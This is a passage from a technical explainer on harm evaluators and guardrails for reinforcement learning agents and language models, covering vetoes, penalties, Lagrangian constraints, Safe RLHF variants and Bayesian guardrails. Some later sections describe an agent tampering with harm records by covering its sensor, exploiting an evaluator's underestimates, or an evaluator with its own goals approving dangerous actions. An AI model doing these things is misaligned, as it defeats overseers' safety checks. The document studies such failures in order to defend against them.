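where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). The filter lets through only safe actions, and it lets through every safe action if the agent proposes it. Searching over all proposals therefore gives the same maximum as searching over safe actions alone. The two problems have the same equation, and because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution. The best achievable values must be equal.

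In the delivery example, suppose the ring road and waiting carried no risk, and the filter replaced the pavement and the school route with waiting. Proposing the pavement, the school route or waiting would then earn 2, and proposing the ring road would earn 6. The maximum is 6, the same as if the agent had only the two safe options. It would still be 6 if the filter replaced the pavement with the ring road instead. The choice of fallback affects how well the agent does while learning, but not the best result it can eventually reach.

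The agent still gives up some reward to be safe. Without the filter, it could earn 9 by driving along the pavement. Under the theorem, the agent loses no more than the difference between what the best policy overall and the best safe policy would earn.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a learned evaluator

A learned evaluator breaks the assumption of a perfect filter in two ways. If it misses a harmful action, the agent can cause harm, so the safety guarantee fails. If it flags a harmless action, the agent may lose the best safe option. For example, if the evaluator wrongly blocked the ring road, the delivery agent's best remaining option would be to wait, and its value would fall from 6 to 2. The formal checks that Krasowski and colleagues review may also block safe actions, but they never permit an unsafe one as long as the underlying model is correct.

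The filter must also stay the same over time. If a developer retrains the evaluator while the agent is learning, the effects of the agent's proposals change, and the guarantee of convergence no longer applies.

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires actions that are certain not to cause harm. In the original delivery example, even waiting has a 1% chance of injuring somebody, so the safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. A threshold on the probability of harm is a much weaker condition. If the evaluator vetoes only actions with more than a 10% chance of harm, it allows the ring road every time, because each trip has a 5% risk. Over 100 deliveries, the chance of at least one injury is 99.4%.

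Part of the argument carries over to an imperfect veto. If the veto never changes and always leaves at least one action available, the agent can still learn the best policy among those the veto permits. That policy may be harmful or needlessly cautious, depending on the evaluator's mistakes. Training the agent for longer won't correct these mistakes, and it may lead the agent to harmful actions that the evaluator misses if those actions earn more reward.

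Oh and colleagues compared a learned filter with one that used a stronger check. They tested both on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or pillars, or drive round a circle without crossing a wall. The first filter relied on a learned estimate of whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than two standard methods without a filter. The second filter simulated the car taking the proposed action and then following its fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and permitted the action only if the car could stop without a collision. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. With either filter, the car matched or exceeded the final performance of the standard methods.

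The second filter had the advantages of an accurate simulator, stationary obstacles and a fallback known to be safe. A delivery vehicle would need to predict what pedestrians will do, and stopping might be dangerous on a busy road.

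## Setting the threshold and the size of the penalty

Driving past the school has a harm score of 0.35, so a veto threshold of 0.39 allows the delivery agent to do it, while a threshold of 0.10 blocks it. A developer can choose the threshold by limiting false alarms, by weighing the harm against the reward, or by limiting the total risk of a whole run. If the system uses a penalty instead of a veto, the developer also has to choose the size of the penalty. A penalty that is badly matched to the threshold can make the agent more dangerous.

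### Fixing the false positive rate

The simplest rule limits how often the evaluator flags harmless actions. The developer scores a sample of harmless actions and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them score above it. With 1,000 harmless actions and a false positive rate of 10%, the threshold goes just below the 100th-highest score. Harmless examples are easy to find, so this rule works even when harmful ones are rare.

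Hendrycks and colleagues set their thresholds this way. The same 10% limit on false alarms gave a threshold of 0.39 for the commonsense morality model and −1.92 for the wellbeing model, which flags actions that score below its threshold. The two numbers are on different scales, and neither measures how much risk is acceptable. Using the same limit made the comparison between the evaluators fair, since both raised false alarms equally often.

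However, it doesn't control how many harmful actions get through. A rough estimate assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width. The morality model, with an area under the ROC curve of 72.5%, would then catch about 33% of harmful actions at this threshold, and the wellbeing model, at 59.4%, would catch about 17%. The agent's behaviour is consistent with the first estimate, because the morality model reduced Immorality by 39%, while the oracle almost eliminated it.

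A fixed false positive rate also does not vary with how serious the harm could be. The same 10% could be too cautious for an agent that might tell a white lie and far too lax for one that might kill somebody. The rate also has to be measured on labelled actions from the setting where the agent will work. Hendrycks and colleagues used the games' own labels, and recommend that researchers who tune a method on those labels do so on five particular games.

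### Weighing the harm against the reward

A developer who can put a cost on the harm can calculate a threshold for each action. Let K be the cost of the harm in reward points and f the fallback action. The system blocks action a if

h(s, a) − h(s, f) > [Q(s, a) − Q(s, f)] ÷ K

The left side is the extra probability of harm compared with the fallback, and the right side is the extra reward divided by the penalty for the harm. For the delivery agent, suppose the penalty for an injury is 20 points and the fallback is to wait, which has a Q-value of 2 and a harm score of 0.01.

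| Action | Extra harm probability | Extra reward ÷ 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pavement | 0.69 | 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35 | Blocked |
| B: past the school | 0.34 | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 | Blocked |
| C: ring road | 0.04 | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20 | Allowed |

The penalty doesn't have to be exact. The system blocks A at any penalty above about 10 points, B above about 18 and C above 100, so any penalty between about 18 and 100 blocks A and B but allows C. People who disagree about whether the penalty for an injury should be 30 points or 80 can still agree on what the agent should do.

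The rule compares each action only with the fallback, so it can allow a poor choice. If each injury counts as a loss of 15 points, the rule allows both B and C, and the agent takes B because it has the higher Q-value. But after subtracting 15 points per expected injury, B is worth 8 − 15 × 0.35 = 2.75 points and C is worth 5.25. A proportional value penalty with a weight of 15 avoids this mistake.

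The rule also has to account for harm from the fallback. If the parcel contains insulin and waiting has a 30% chance of harming the customer, B adds only 5 percentage points of risk, so the rule allows it with a penalty of 20. The rule also needs true probabilities of harm, so it can't use the raw scores of a classifier trained on balanced data. If the probabilities are uncertain, the threshold needs a further adjustment.

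### Budgeting risk over a whole run

A developer can also start from the total risk of a whole run and work back to a limit for each step. If each of 25 steps has an independent 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − 0.9²⁵ = 93%

To hold the total to 5%, the risk p at each step must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05, so p is about 0.2%. Dividing 5% by 25 gives almost the same answer. Dividing also works when the risks aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

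The steps don't need equal shares of the risk. A warehouse robot could use 3 percentage points of its 5% to cross a busy aisle, leaving about 0.08% for each of the other 24 steps. The system then has to keep a running total.

Sometimes no available action fits the risk budget. A limit of 0.2% would block all four of the delivery agent's actions, including waiting, which has a 1% risk. The developer would then have to accept a higher total risk, give the agent fewer deliveries or find a safer fallback.

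Bharadhwaj and colleagues adjust the threshold during training. Their designer chooses a limit χ on the probability of failure in an episode, and the threshold for each action is

τ = (1 − γ) · (χ − the average failure rate in the previous round of training)

With γ at 0.99, a limit of 10% and a recent failure rate of 4%, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006. The formula spreads the remaining 6 percentage points over about 100 steps. The threshold starts at zero and returns to zero whenever failures reach the limit. If an action fails the check, the agent draws another from its policy. After 100 unsuccessful draws, it takes the drawn action with the lowest estimated risk.

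Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, but the bound can be very loose. It includes a term for how much the policy has changed, divided by (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this division multiplies the term by 10,000, so unless the updates are tiny, the bound can exceed 100% and provide no information.

### How large the penalty has to be

If the delivery agent always takes the highest Q-value, a penalty on the pavement has to exceed 1 before the school route overtakes it. An agent that chooses by softmax responds more gradually:

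| Penalty on the pavement | Agent that takes the highest Q-value | Softmax agent's chance of taking the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pavement | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | Pavement | 59.2% |
| 1 | Tie | 46.8% |
| 3 | School route | 10.6% |
| 10 | School route | 0.01% |

Hendrycks and colleagues used a penalty of 10 points, which is practically a veto. It also blocks harmless actions that the evaluator flags by mistake, and at their threshold the evaluator flags one harmless action in ten.

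The threshold and the penalty have to be set together. Suppose the penalty is 2 points and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. With a threshold of 0.39, only the pavement loses points. Its value falls to 7, so the agent takes the school route, which is worth 8. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.10 to be more careful, the school route also loses points and falls to 6. The agent then goes back to the pavement, which is still worth 7, and its chance of injuring somebody doubles from 35% to 70%. At the lower threshold, the penalty has to exceed 3 points before the agent takes the ring road. A safe rule is to make a fixed penalty larger than the biggest advantage any flagged action could have over the best unflagged one.

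### Letting the weight adjust itself

These advantages are often hard to know in advance, especially for an agent that is still learning. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots in a simulated world, criticises fixed penalties because the results depend heavily on a weight chosen by hand.

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a limit d on the average harm, and the training process finds the weight. The agent maximises

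average reward − λ · (average harm − d)

The penalty weight λ is then called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the system updates it:

λ ← max{0, λ + η · (measured average harm − d)}

The step size η controls how quickly the weight changes. The weight rises when harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it.

In the delivery agent example, the limit is 0.10, the step size is 10 and the weight λ starts at zero. In each round, the agent learns to take the action with the highest Q − λh.

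| Round | Weight λ | Agent's choice | Average harm | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pavement | 0.70 | 10 × (0.70 − 0.10) = +6.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | School route | 0.35 | 10 × (0.35 − 0.10) = +2.5 |
| 3 | 8.5 | Ring road | 0.05 | 10 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.5 |

After round 3 the weight is 8.0, and it keeps falling by 0.5 a round. When it reaches 6.5, the agent goes past the school again, which raises the weight to 9.0. From then on, the agent takes the ring road five times and the school route once in every six rounds. Its average harm is (5 × 0.05 + 0.35) ÷ 6 = 0.10, which is exactly the limit.

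The agent uses its whole allowance of harm because doing so raises its average Q-value from 6 to 6.33. A fixed weight of 10 would have kept it on the ring road every time. A designer who wants as little harm as possible shouldn't set the limit at the highest tolerable level and expect the agent to stay well below it.

The agent also breaks the limit while the weight is rising. This lasts two rounds in the example, but would last 20 with a step size of 1. A higher starting weight shortens this period. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the usual algorithms of this kind don't guarantee that any single run is safe, and errors in estimating the average can cause them to exceed even the average limit.

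### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark a response as safe only if it raised no concern in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model is a harm evaluator that gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones.

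Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Since standard reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, they limited the average cost instead. They updated the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it above zero:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

In the first of three rounds, the penalty weight λ started at 1, the step size α was 0.01 and the cost limit was 0. If the average cost were 5, one update would raise λ from 1 to about 1.05. The later rounds used a stricter limit of −3.

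On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after the third round. The multiplier was responsible for only part of this drop, because before the second and third rounds the researchers also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest (0.01 and 0.5) and the highest (5, 10 and 100) improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4's comparisons of the responses. This shows that trying a few weights can miss a good one, but not that every fixed weight is worse than the adjustable multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

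Later researchers have applied the same idea more widely. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trained an agent for simulated general practice with limits on unsafe decisions and on the cost of tests. Compared with ordinary training, the limits improved both measures of safety and raised diagnostic accuracy by 11.8 percentage points. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while a language model generates a response, without changing the model itself.

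### Why an average limit can permit severe harm

When a limit applies to the average cost, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is harmful. The paper calls this "safety compensation".

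They fix this by replacing each cost C with max{0, C}. The average is then 2.5, and a harmless response can no longer offset a harmful one. The penalty weight never falls in this method, though it has an upper limit.

| Training of Alpaca-7B | Safe responses according to the cost model | Safe responses according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 96.08% | 72.03% |

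Both judges rated the new method as safer, but GPT-4 found far more unsafe responses than the cost model did. The cost model's figures may be too favourable because it also guided the training. The two columns come from different sets of prompts.

Even without negative costs, many slight harms can have the same average as one catastrophe. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 trips. One causes 1 unit of harm on each of 100 trips, and the other causes 100 units on a single trip. Both average 0.1 units per trip. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging only the worst cases. Over the worst 1% of trips, the first agent averages 1 unit and the second averages 10.

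Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, trained models to improve on the original model's whole distribution of harm scores. Designers can choose how much weight to give the worst cases. With CVaR weights, 97% of responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but the CVaR model had a higher average harm score and was less helpful. A version trained on a single percentile of the distribution gave safe responses only 88% of the time, and its results varied widely between training runs.

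These percentages also come from the cost model used in training. When GPT-4o-mini compared responses to a separate set of harmful prompts, it rated the CVaR model's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, and the rest were ties. The independent evidence for a benefit is therefore weak.

### Testing the limit before release

Even the average cost may be above the limit after training, because the system estimates it from a sample. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a test on prompts that they keep out of training. The model passes only if

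average cost + t · (standard deviation ÷ √m) ≤ limit

where m is the number of test responses and t depends on the required confidence. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and the required confidence is 90%. With 4,000 responses, the left side is about −0.3 and the model passes. With 100, it is about 0.8 and the model fails, although its average is the same. If the model fails, the method returns no model, and the developer can go back to the old one.

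In 30 trials at 90% confidence, the method never released a model that broke the limit. This is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10%, but the true rate could still be about 9%. The researchers also tried five increasingly strict limits, with one trial for each. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee covers only the average cost measured by the cost model, and it holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

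### How evaluator bias moves the limit

For a value penalty or a veto, the evaluator mainly has to rank harmful actions above harmless ones. A limit on average harm also requires the average score to be right. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows that if the evaluator overstates the rate of harm by b, the multiplier settles where the true rate is

true rate = limit − b

If the limit is 10% and the evaluator overstates harm by 4 percentage points, the system enforces a true limit of 6%. If it overstates harm by 16 points, the true rate would have to be −6%, which is impossible, so the multiplier rises to its cap. If it understates harm by 10 points, an agent with a true rate of 15% appears to have a rate of 5%, and the multiplier stays at zero.

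The MACHIAVELLI disutility classifier flagged about 13.8% of actions when only 1.9% were harmful. A system that tried to hold its flags to 5% would keep raising the penalty weight, even though the true rate of harm was already well below that limit.

Han trained a model that answers questions about images, with separate 10% limits on harmful help and on refusals of harmless requests. The evaluator overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the multiplier for refusals kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, although it was refusing only about 2% of harmless requests. Correcting the evaluator's average took about 200 labelled responses for each question the evaluator answered.

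| Training | Harmful responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts |
|---|---|
| No limit | 8.9% |
| Limits with uncorrected scores | 7.6% |
| Limits with corrected scores | 4.8% |

Some training methods also cancel the multiplier's effect. The popular method group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two responses to a harmful request have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and each earns a reward of 1 − (1 + λ)h, where λ is the multiplier and h is the harm score. With λ = 0 the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, and with λ = 4 they are 0 and −1. GRPO converts both pairs to 1 and −1, so the higher multiplier has no effect. In Han's experiments with this method, the multiplier climbed above 3, yet 10.2% of responses were harmful, more than without any limit. *Constrained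 Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) solves this by scaling reward and harm separately before applying the multiplier.

Even with a corrected evaluator, the rate of harm in new situations may not match the limit. In another set of runs, Han tried limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, and the models gave harmful responses to 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% of new prompts. Each stricter limit led to less harm, but the model with the 5% limit still exceeded it.

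### Stricter thresholds for grave harms

If the harm score is a probability, grave harms need their own, stricter threshold, because otherwise a 5% chance of a death would be treated the same as a 5% chance of a bruise. The system should block an action when the extra risk exceeds the action's gain over the fallback divided by the penalty for the harm. For an action that earns 2 points more than the fallback, that limit is 10% if the penalty is 20 points and 0.1% if it is 2,000. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this 100-to-1 ratio for murder and theft.

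Constrained reinforcement learning can use a separate limit and multiplier for each kind of harm, much as Han does for harmful help and for refusals. Separate limits prevent an agent from making up for more killings by telling fewer lies, which a single limit on total harm would allow.

A stricter threshold brings more false alarms, and about nine in ten flags from the MACHIAVELLI killing classifier were already false. It is also hard to check that a stricter threshold catches nearly every harmful action. If an evaluator catches all of 100 test cases, its recall is probably above 97%, but showing that it is above 99% takes about 300 cases without a miss. There may not be that many examples of a rare and serious harm. For the gravest harms, a rule that forbids a whole type of action may be more reliable than a finely chosen threshold.

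### Who should choose the numbers

Most of this research leaves the choice to whoever trains or runs the system. Han assumes an operator states the acceptable rates. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues let practitioners choose how much weight to give the worst cases, and suggest that a medical system may need to tolerate almost no harm, while a general assistant can tolerate more.

The operator of a delivery fleet has a reason to choose lax limits, because it earns the reward while pedestrians bear most of the risk. Engineers are well placed to choose the step size and the multiplier's cap, which are technical settings. But the penalty for an injury and the acceptable rate of harm are decisions about other people's safety, so somebody who answers to those people, such as a regulator, should make them. The operator shouldn't be able to change them after seeing how much they reduce the reward.

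Any threshold also implies how heavily the developer weighs harm against reward, and an outsider can calculate that weight. By allowing the school route when the agent could wait, a developer accepts 34 percentage points of extra risk for 6 extra points of reward. This makes sense only if an injury counts for less than 6 ÷ 0.34 = 17.6 points, which is less than the agent earns from three deliveries by the ring road. A regulator or a local resident may find that figure easier to judge than a threshold of 0.39.

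## Allowing for uncertainty in the harm estimate

A threshold protects people only if the harm score is close to the true probability of harm. Often the data fit several theories of how the world works that give very different probabilities of harm for the same action, and a single score doesn't show this disagreement.

Suppose the delivery agent is considering a side street it has never used. It starts with three equally plausible theories about the street, then makes a few observations, such as how much traffic there is at the junction.

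| Theory | Chance of these observations if the theory is true | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty: almost nobody uses the street | 14% | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Mixed: people cross now and then | 5% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| School: pupils are about to come out | 1% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

A theory's posterior is its probability after the observations. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior (its probability beforehand, here 1/3) by the chance of the observations under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across the theories.

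The average harm probability, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.007 + 0.025 + 0.030 = 0.062. This is below the threshold of 0.08, so the system allows the agent to take the street. If the priors are sensible, 0.062 is a fair estimate for a single trip. But the true probability is 0.01, 0.10 or 0.60, and if the school theory is right, the system has allowed an action that will probably injure somebody. The average would also be 0.062 if all three theories gave that probability, but there would then be no such danger.

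### A committee with one correct member

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee of wise people. Every member's theory fits the data and one member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates can understate the harm if the correct member is in a worried minority. The highest estimate is never too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's.

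However, a large set of theories will nearly always include one that predicts disaster from any given action. The researchers therefore use only theories that are reasonably plausible given the data, and they prove under what conditions the resulting estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. A guardrail (their name for a component that vetoes actions) can then compare this estimate with a threshold. The method works with any yes-or-no definition of harm.

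### The bound for independent data

The simpler result assumes that observations are drawn independently from one unchanging source. It also assumes that the theories all make different predictions, that they can be numbered in a list, possibly an infinite one, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The true theory's posterior probability then approaches 1 as data accumulate.

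The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the estimate can't be too low. Write T for the true theory, C for the chosen one and h for a theory's harm probability:

posterior(T) × h(C) ≥ posterior(C) × h(C) ≥ posterior(T) × h(T)

The left inequality holds because T has the highest posterior, and the right one because C has the highest product. Dividing by posterior(T) gives h(C) ≥ h(T).

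In the side street example, the school theory has the highest product, so the estimate is 0.60 and the guardrail blocks the action. But the guarantee holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much. Suppose the school theory is true, but misleading early observations have lowered its posterior to 0.02, with the empty theory at 0.73 and the mixed theory at 0.25. The mixed theory then has the highest product, so the estimate is 0.10, which is far too low.

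Gathering enough evidence about a rare harm can take a long time. If an action injures somebody on 2% of trips and a rival theory puts the risk at 1%, the evidence takes about 1,200 trips on average to favour the true figure by 100 to 1. The action would injure about 24 people in that time.

### The bound for changing data

A learning agent's data are not independent, because its past observations affect where it goes and therefore what it observes next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far, though it may never approach 1.

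The argument uses the number 1 ÷ posterior(T), which never rises on average when T is true. In the example, the prior is 1/3, so the number starts at 3. It would have to reach 25 for the posterior to fall to 0.04. If the chance of that were above 12%, the number's average would be above 0.12 × 25 = 3, which is impossible. The true theory's posterior therefore has at least an 88% chance of staying above 0.04 forever.

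The guardrail uses this fact to build a cautious set of theories. It lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories above it on the list)

The harm estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories in the set. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how unlikely a theory can be and still stay in the set. In the example, the mixed theory stays in if α is at most 0.25 ÷ 0.95 = 0.26, and the school theory stays in if α is at most 0.05.

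| Rule | Harm estimate | Decision at a threshold of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 0.062 | Allow |
| Cautious set, α = 0.1 | 0.10 | Block |
| Cautious set, α = 0.04 | 0.60 | Block |
| Highest product of posterior and harm | 0.60 | Block |

The theorem applies when α is less than δ times the true theory's prior. The estimate then has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never being too low for any action at any step, however long the agent runs. With priors of 1/3, this lower bound is 88% at α = 0.04 and 70% at α = 0.1.

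A stronger guarantee or a longer list of theories requires a smaller α. For a 99% guarantee, α has to be about 0.003 with three equally likely theories and about 0.00000001 with a million. When α is that small, the set includes nearly every theory that the data haven't firmly ruled out, and one of them will probably predict harm.

Evidence against a theory that predicts harm can make the guardrail less strict. If the agent sees something that is a tenth as likely under the school theory as under the others, such as locked school gates, that theory's posterior falls to about 0.005. The theory then drops out of the set at α = 0.04, and the harm estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.10.

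### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds fail if the true theory has a prior of zero, meaning the evaluator doesn't include it. Suppose a manoeuvre causes harm half the time, but the evaluator includes only two theories, with risks of 30% and 70%. After a run with five more harmless outcomes than harmful ones, the odds favour the 30% theory by (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. At α = 0.04, the 70% theory drops out of the set, and the estimate of 30% is too low. Bengio and colleagues use a coin example to prove that the posterior never settles in such a case, but keeps swinging from near-certainty in one wrong theory to near-certainty in the other.

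With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but a theory can fit most observations well and still underestimate the harm from one rare action. A list of theories about a real city is also unlikely to include one that is right in every detail. The researchers treat this as an open problem and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as a careful person imagines a few ways a plan could go wrong.

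### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simple game with 10 actions and up to 25 steps. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action. A hidden list determines which features earn reward, and the agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. Each reward includes random noise, and the agent updates these probabilities after every step.

The game "explodes" and ends if a reward exceeds a set level, so the actions that pay best are also the most dangerous. The researchers chose this rule to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several thresholds:

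- **Oracle.** This guardrail used the true harm probability. It almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1 explosions were common, since even a permitted risk adds up over 25 steps.
- **Average over theories.** There were no explosions at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and the agent generally earned less than with the oracle.
- **Highest product.** This guardrail was very conservative, although the game breaks its assumption of independent data.
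- **Cautious set.** With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The cautious set's estimates were too high more often than the theorem requires, but most of the overestimates were for fairly safe actions. Among actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a high α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A developer who checks only how often the estimates are too high could therefore miss the most important errors, which are underestimates for dangerous actions.

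The game was also an easy test, because the true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates and the computer could calculate the posterior for all of them. Even so, no setting of α was clearly better than the plain average. For the theorem to give a 90% guarantee in this game, α would have to be below about 0.0001, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything and the agent can hardly act.

### Harm that goes unrecorded

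An evaluator trained on outcomes relies on records of harm. Suppose two theories differ only in whether the signal H means that harm occurred or that the system recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict exactly the same data, so if they start out equally likely, they are still equally likely after a million records.

The first mistake in the records is evidence for the wrong theory. Suppose the agent hits somebody while mud covers its sensor, and the log shows no collision. The "recorded" theory predicts this result, while the "occurred" theory predicts that the log would show a collision. An evaluator that converges on the "recorded" theory will score covering the sensor as a good way to prevent harm.

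Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. If α is small enough, the cautious set very probably contains both theories as long as the records have never failed. If the "occurred" theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail gives tampering a high harm estimate and blocks the first attempt.

This protects only against tampering that the evaluator can foresee. It doesn't help if mud gets on the sensor by accident. The data then no longer come from the process that the theorem assumes, so the true theory can drop out of the set. A developer can reduce the risk by checking the records against sources that the agent can't affect, such as hospital reports.

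### From the bound to a usable guardrail

Calculating a posterior over all plausible theories is impossible outside small games, and finding the most worrying plausible theory for each action is harder still. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both. These networks make errors that the bound doesn't cover, and an agent that keeps proposing actions may learn to find the ones whose harm the networks underestimate.

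A substitute that takes less computation, but lacks the theorem's guarantee, is to train several evaluators and use the highest harm score among them. Ju and colleagues similarly give more weight to their most pessimistic safety critics. Disagreement between the evaluators is a useful warning, but evaluators trained on the same data may all miss the same hazard.

Excessive caution is another open problem. Some simple theories predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of past data. One such theory might predict that the agent's first trip on a new bridge will cause an accident. The researchers suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea, in which the agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing reward risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall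 compared with its best mentor shrinks towards zero over time. It also proves that the agent's own reward-seeking won't cause any given event with a simple description before a mentor has caused it. These proofs assume an idealised agent that no computer could run, and practical approximations have yet to be developed.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

An evaluator with goals of its own could give a dangerous action a low harm score because the action would further those goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an evaluator without goals, called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories of causes and effects, and a neural network that answers questions by averaging over those theories. It learns from fixed data, receives no reward for what happens after it answers, and keeps no memory from one question to the next.

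The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. When several theories fit the data equally well, ordinary training can leave a network relying on just one. An evaluator that relied on the empty-street theory would give the side street a harm score of 0.01.

Scientist AI would also consider different interpretations of a safety rule. "Don't endanger pedestrians" might cover only collisions, or also forcing somebody to jump out of the way. The guardrail would generate plausible interpretations, estimate the probability that the action violates at least one, and block the action if that probability is too high.

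Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when the harm estimate is unreliable. For example, if the limit is 5%, the guardrail should block an action with an estimated risk of 4% when the likely range is 1% to 9%. More data or computing time may narrow that range. The researchers also want the guardrail to reject questions that assume something impossible. The probability of harm given a premise is the probability of both divided by the probability of the premise, so if the premise has probability zero, the answer is undefined and training can't correct it.

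The proposal halves a theory's prior for every extra bit needed to describe it, which favours simple theories. This is a sensible way to choose between explanations, but it makes the cautious set hard to use. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, its prior is roughly 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be ten times smaller still for a 90% guarantee. Averaging over theories avoids this problem but loses the guarantee.

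Nobody has yet built the full system. The methods for generating theories have worked only in narrow fields where theories are short. As a first step, the researchers plan to adapt existing language models to estimate risks and give short explanations. They say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and they call for more research on agents that hide their goals.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a model's predictions of what an agent's action will lead to. Giving the predictions more influence didn't steadily improve safety. Blocking actions based on the predictions sometimes helped, depending on the model and the environment, but it could also reduce the number of tasks completed and cost much more to run. The results are a reason for caution about prediction in general, but they don't test the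 Scientist AI proposal, because these guardrails didn't average over theories as Scientist AI would.

### Measuring harm against giving no answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a mathematical argument. The paper's predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and its ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior given its data. A guardrail uses the same predictor to check whether releasing an answer would cause harm.

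The comparison is with abstaining, which means giving no answer. The guardrail withholds an answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

Here α is a threshold for each query, unlike the α that defines the cautious set. Using log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) makes the rule very sensitive to rare harms and much less sensitive to common ones:

| Harm probability if withheld | If released | Increase in log-odds | Decision at α = 0.5 |
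|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | Withhold |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

The last answer passes even though it adds ten percentage points of risk, while the one above it fails after adding only one. A developer who cares about the number of people harmed would also need to limit the increase in probability. The rule also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, which isn't true when a customer is waiting for insulin. The researchers say such cases need a separate analysis.

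Many answers that each pass the check can together cause serious harm. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases add up, the total increase of 5 turns a 0.1% chance of harm into 13%. The researchers therefore set a second threshold, A, for the whole period of use. They call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than A compared with always abstaining.

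### What the 2026 theorem proves

The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The researchers group randomly initialised predictors by training error and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

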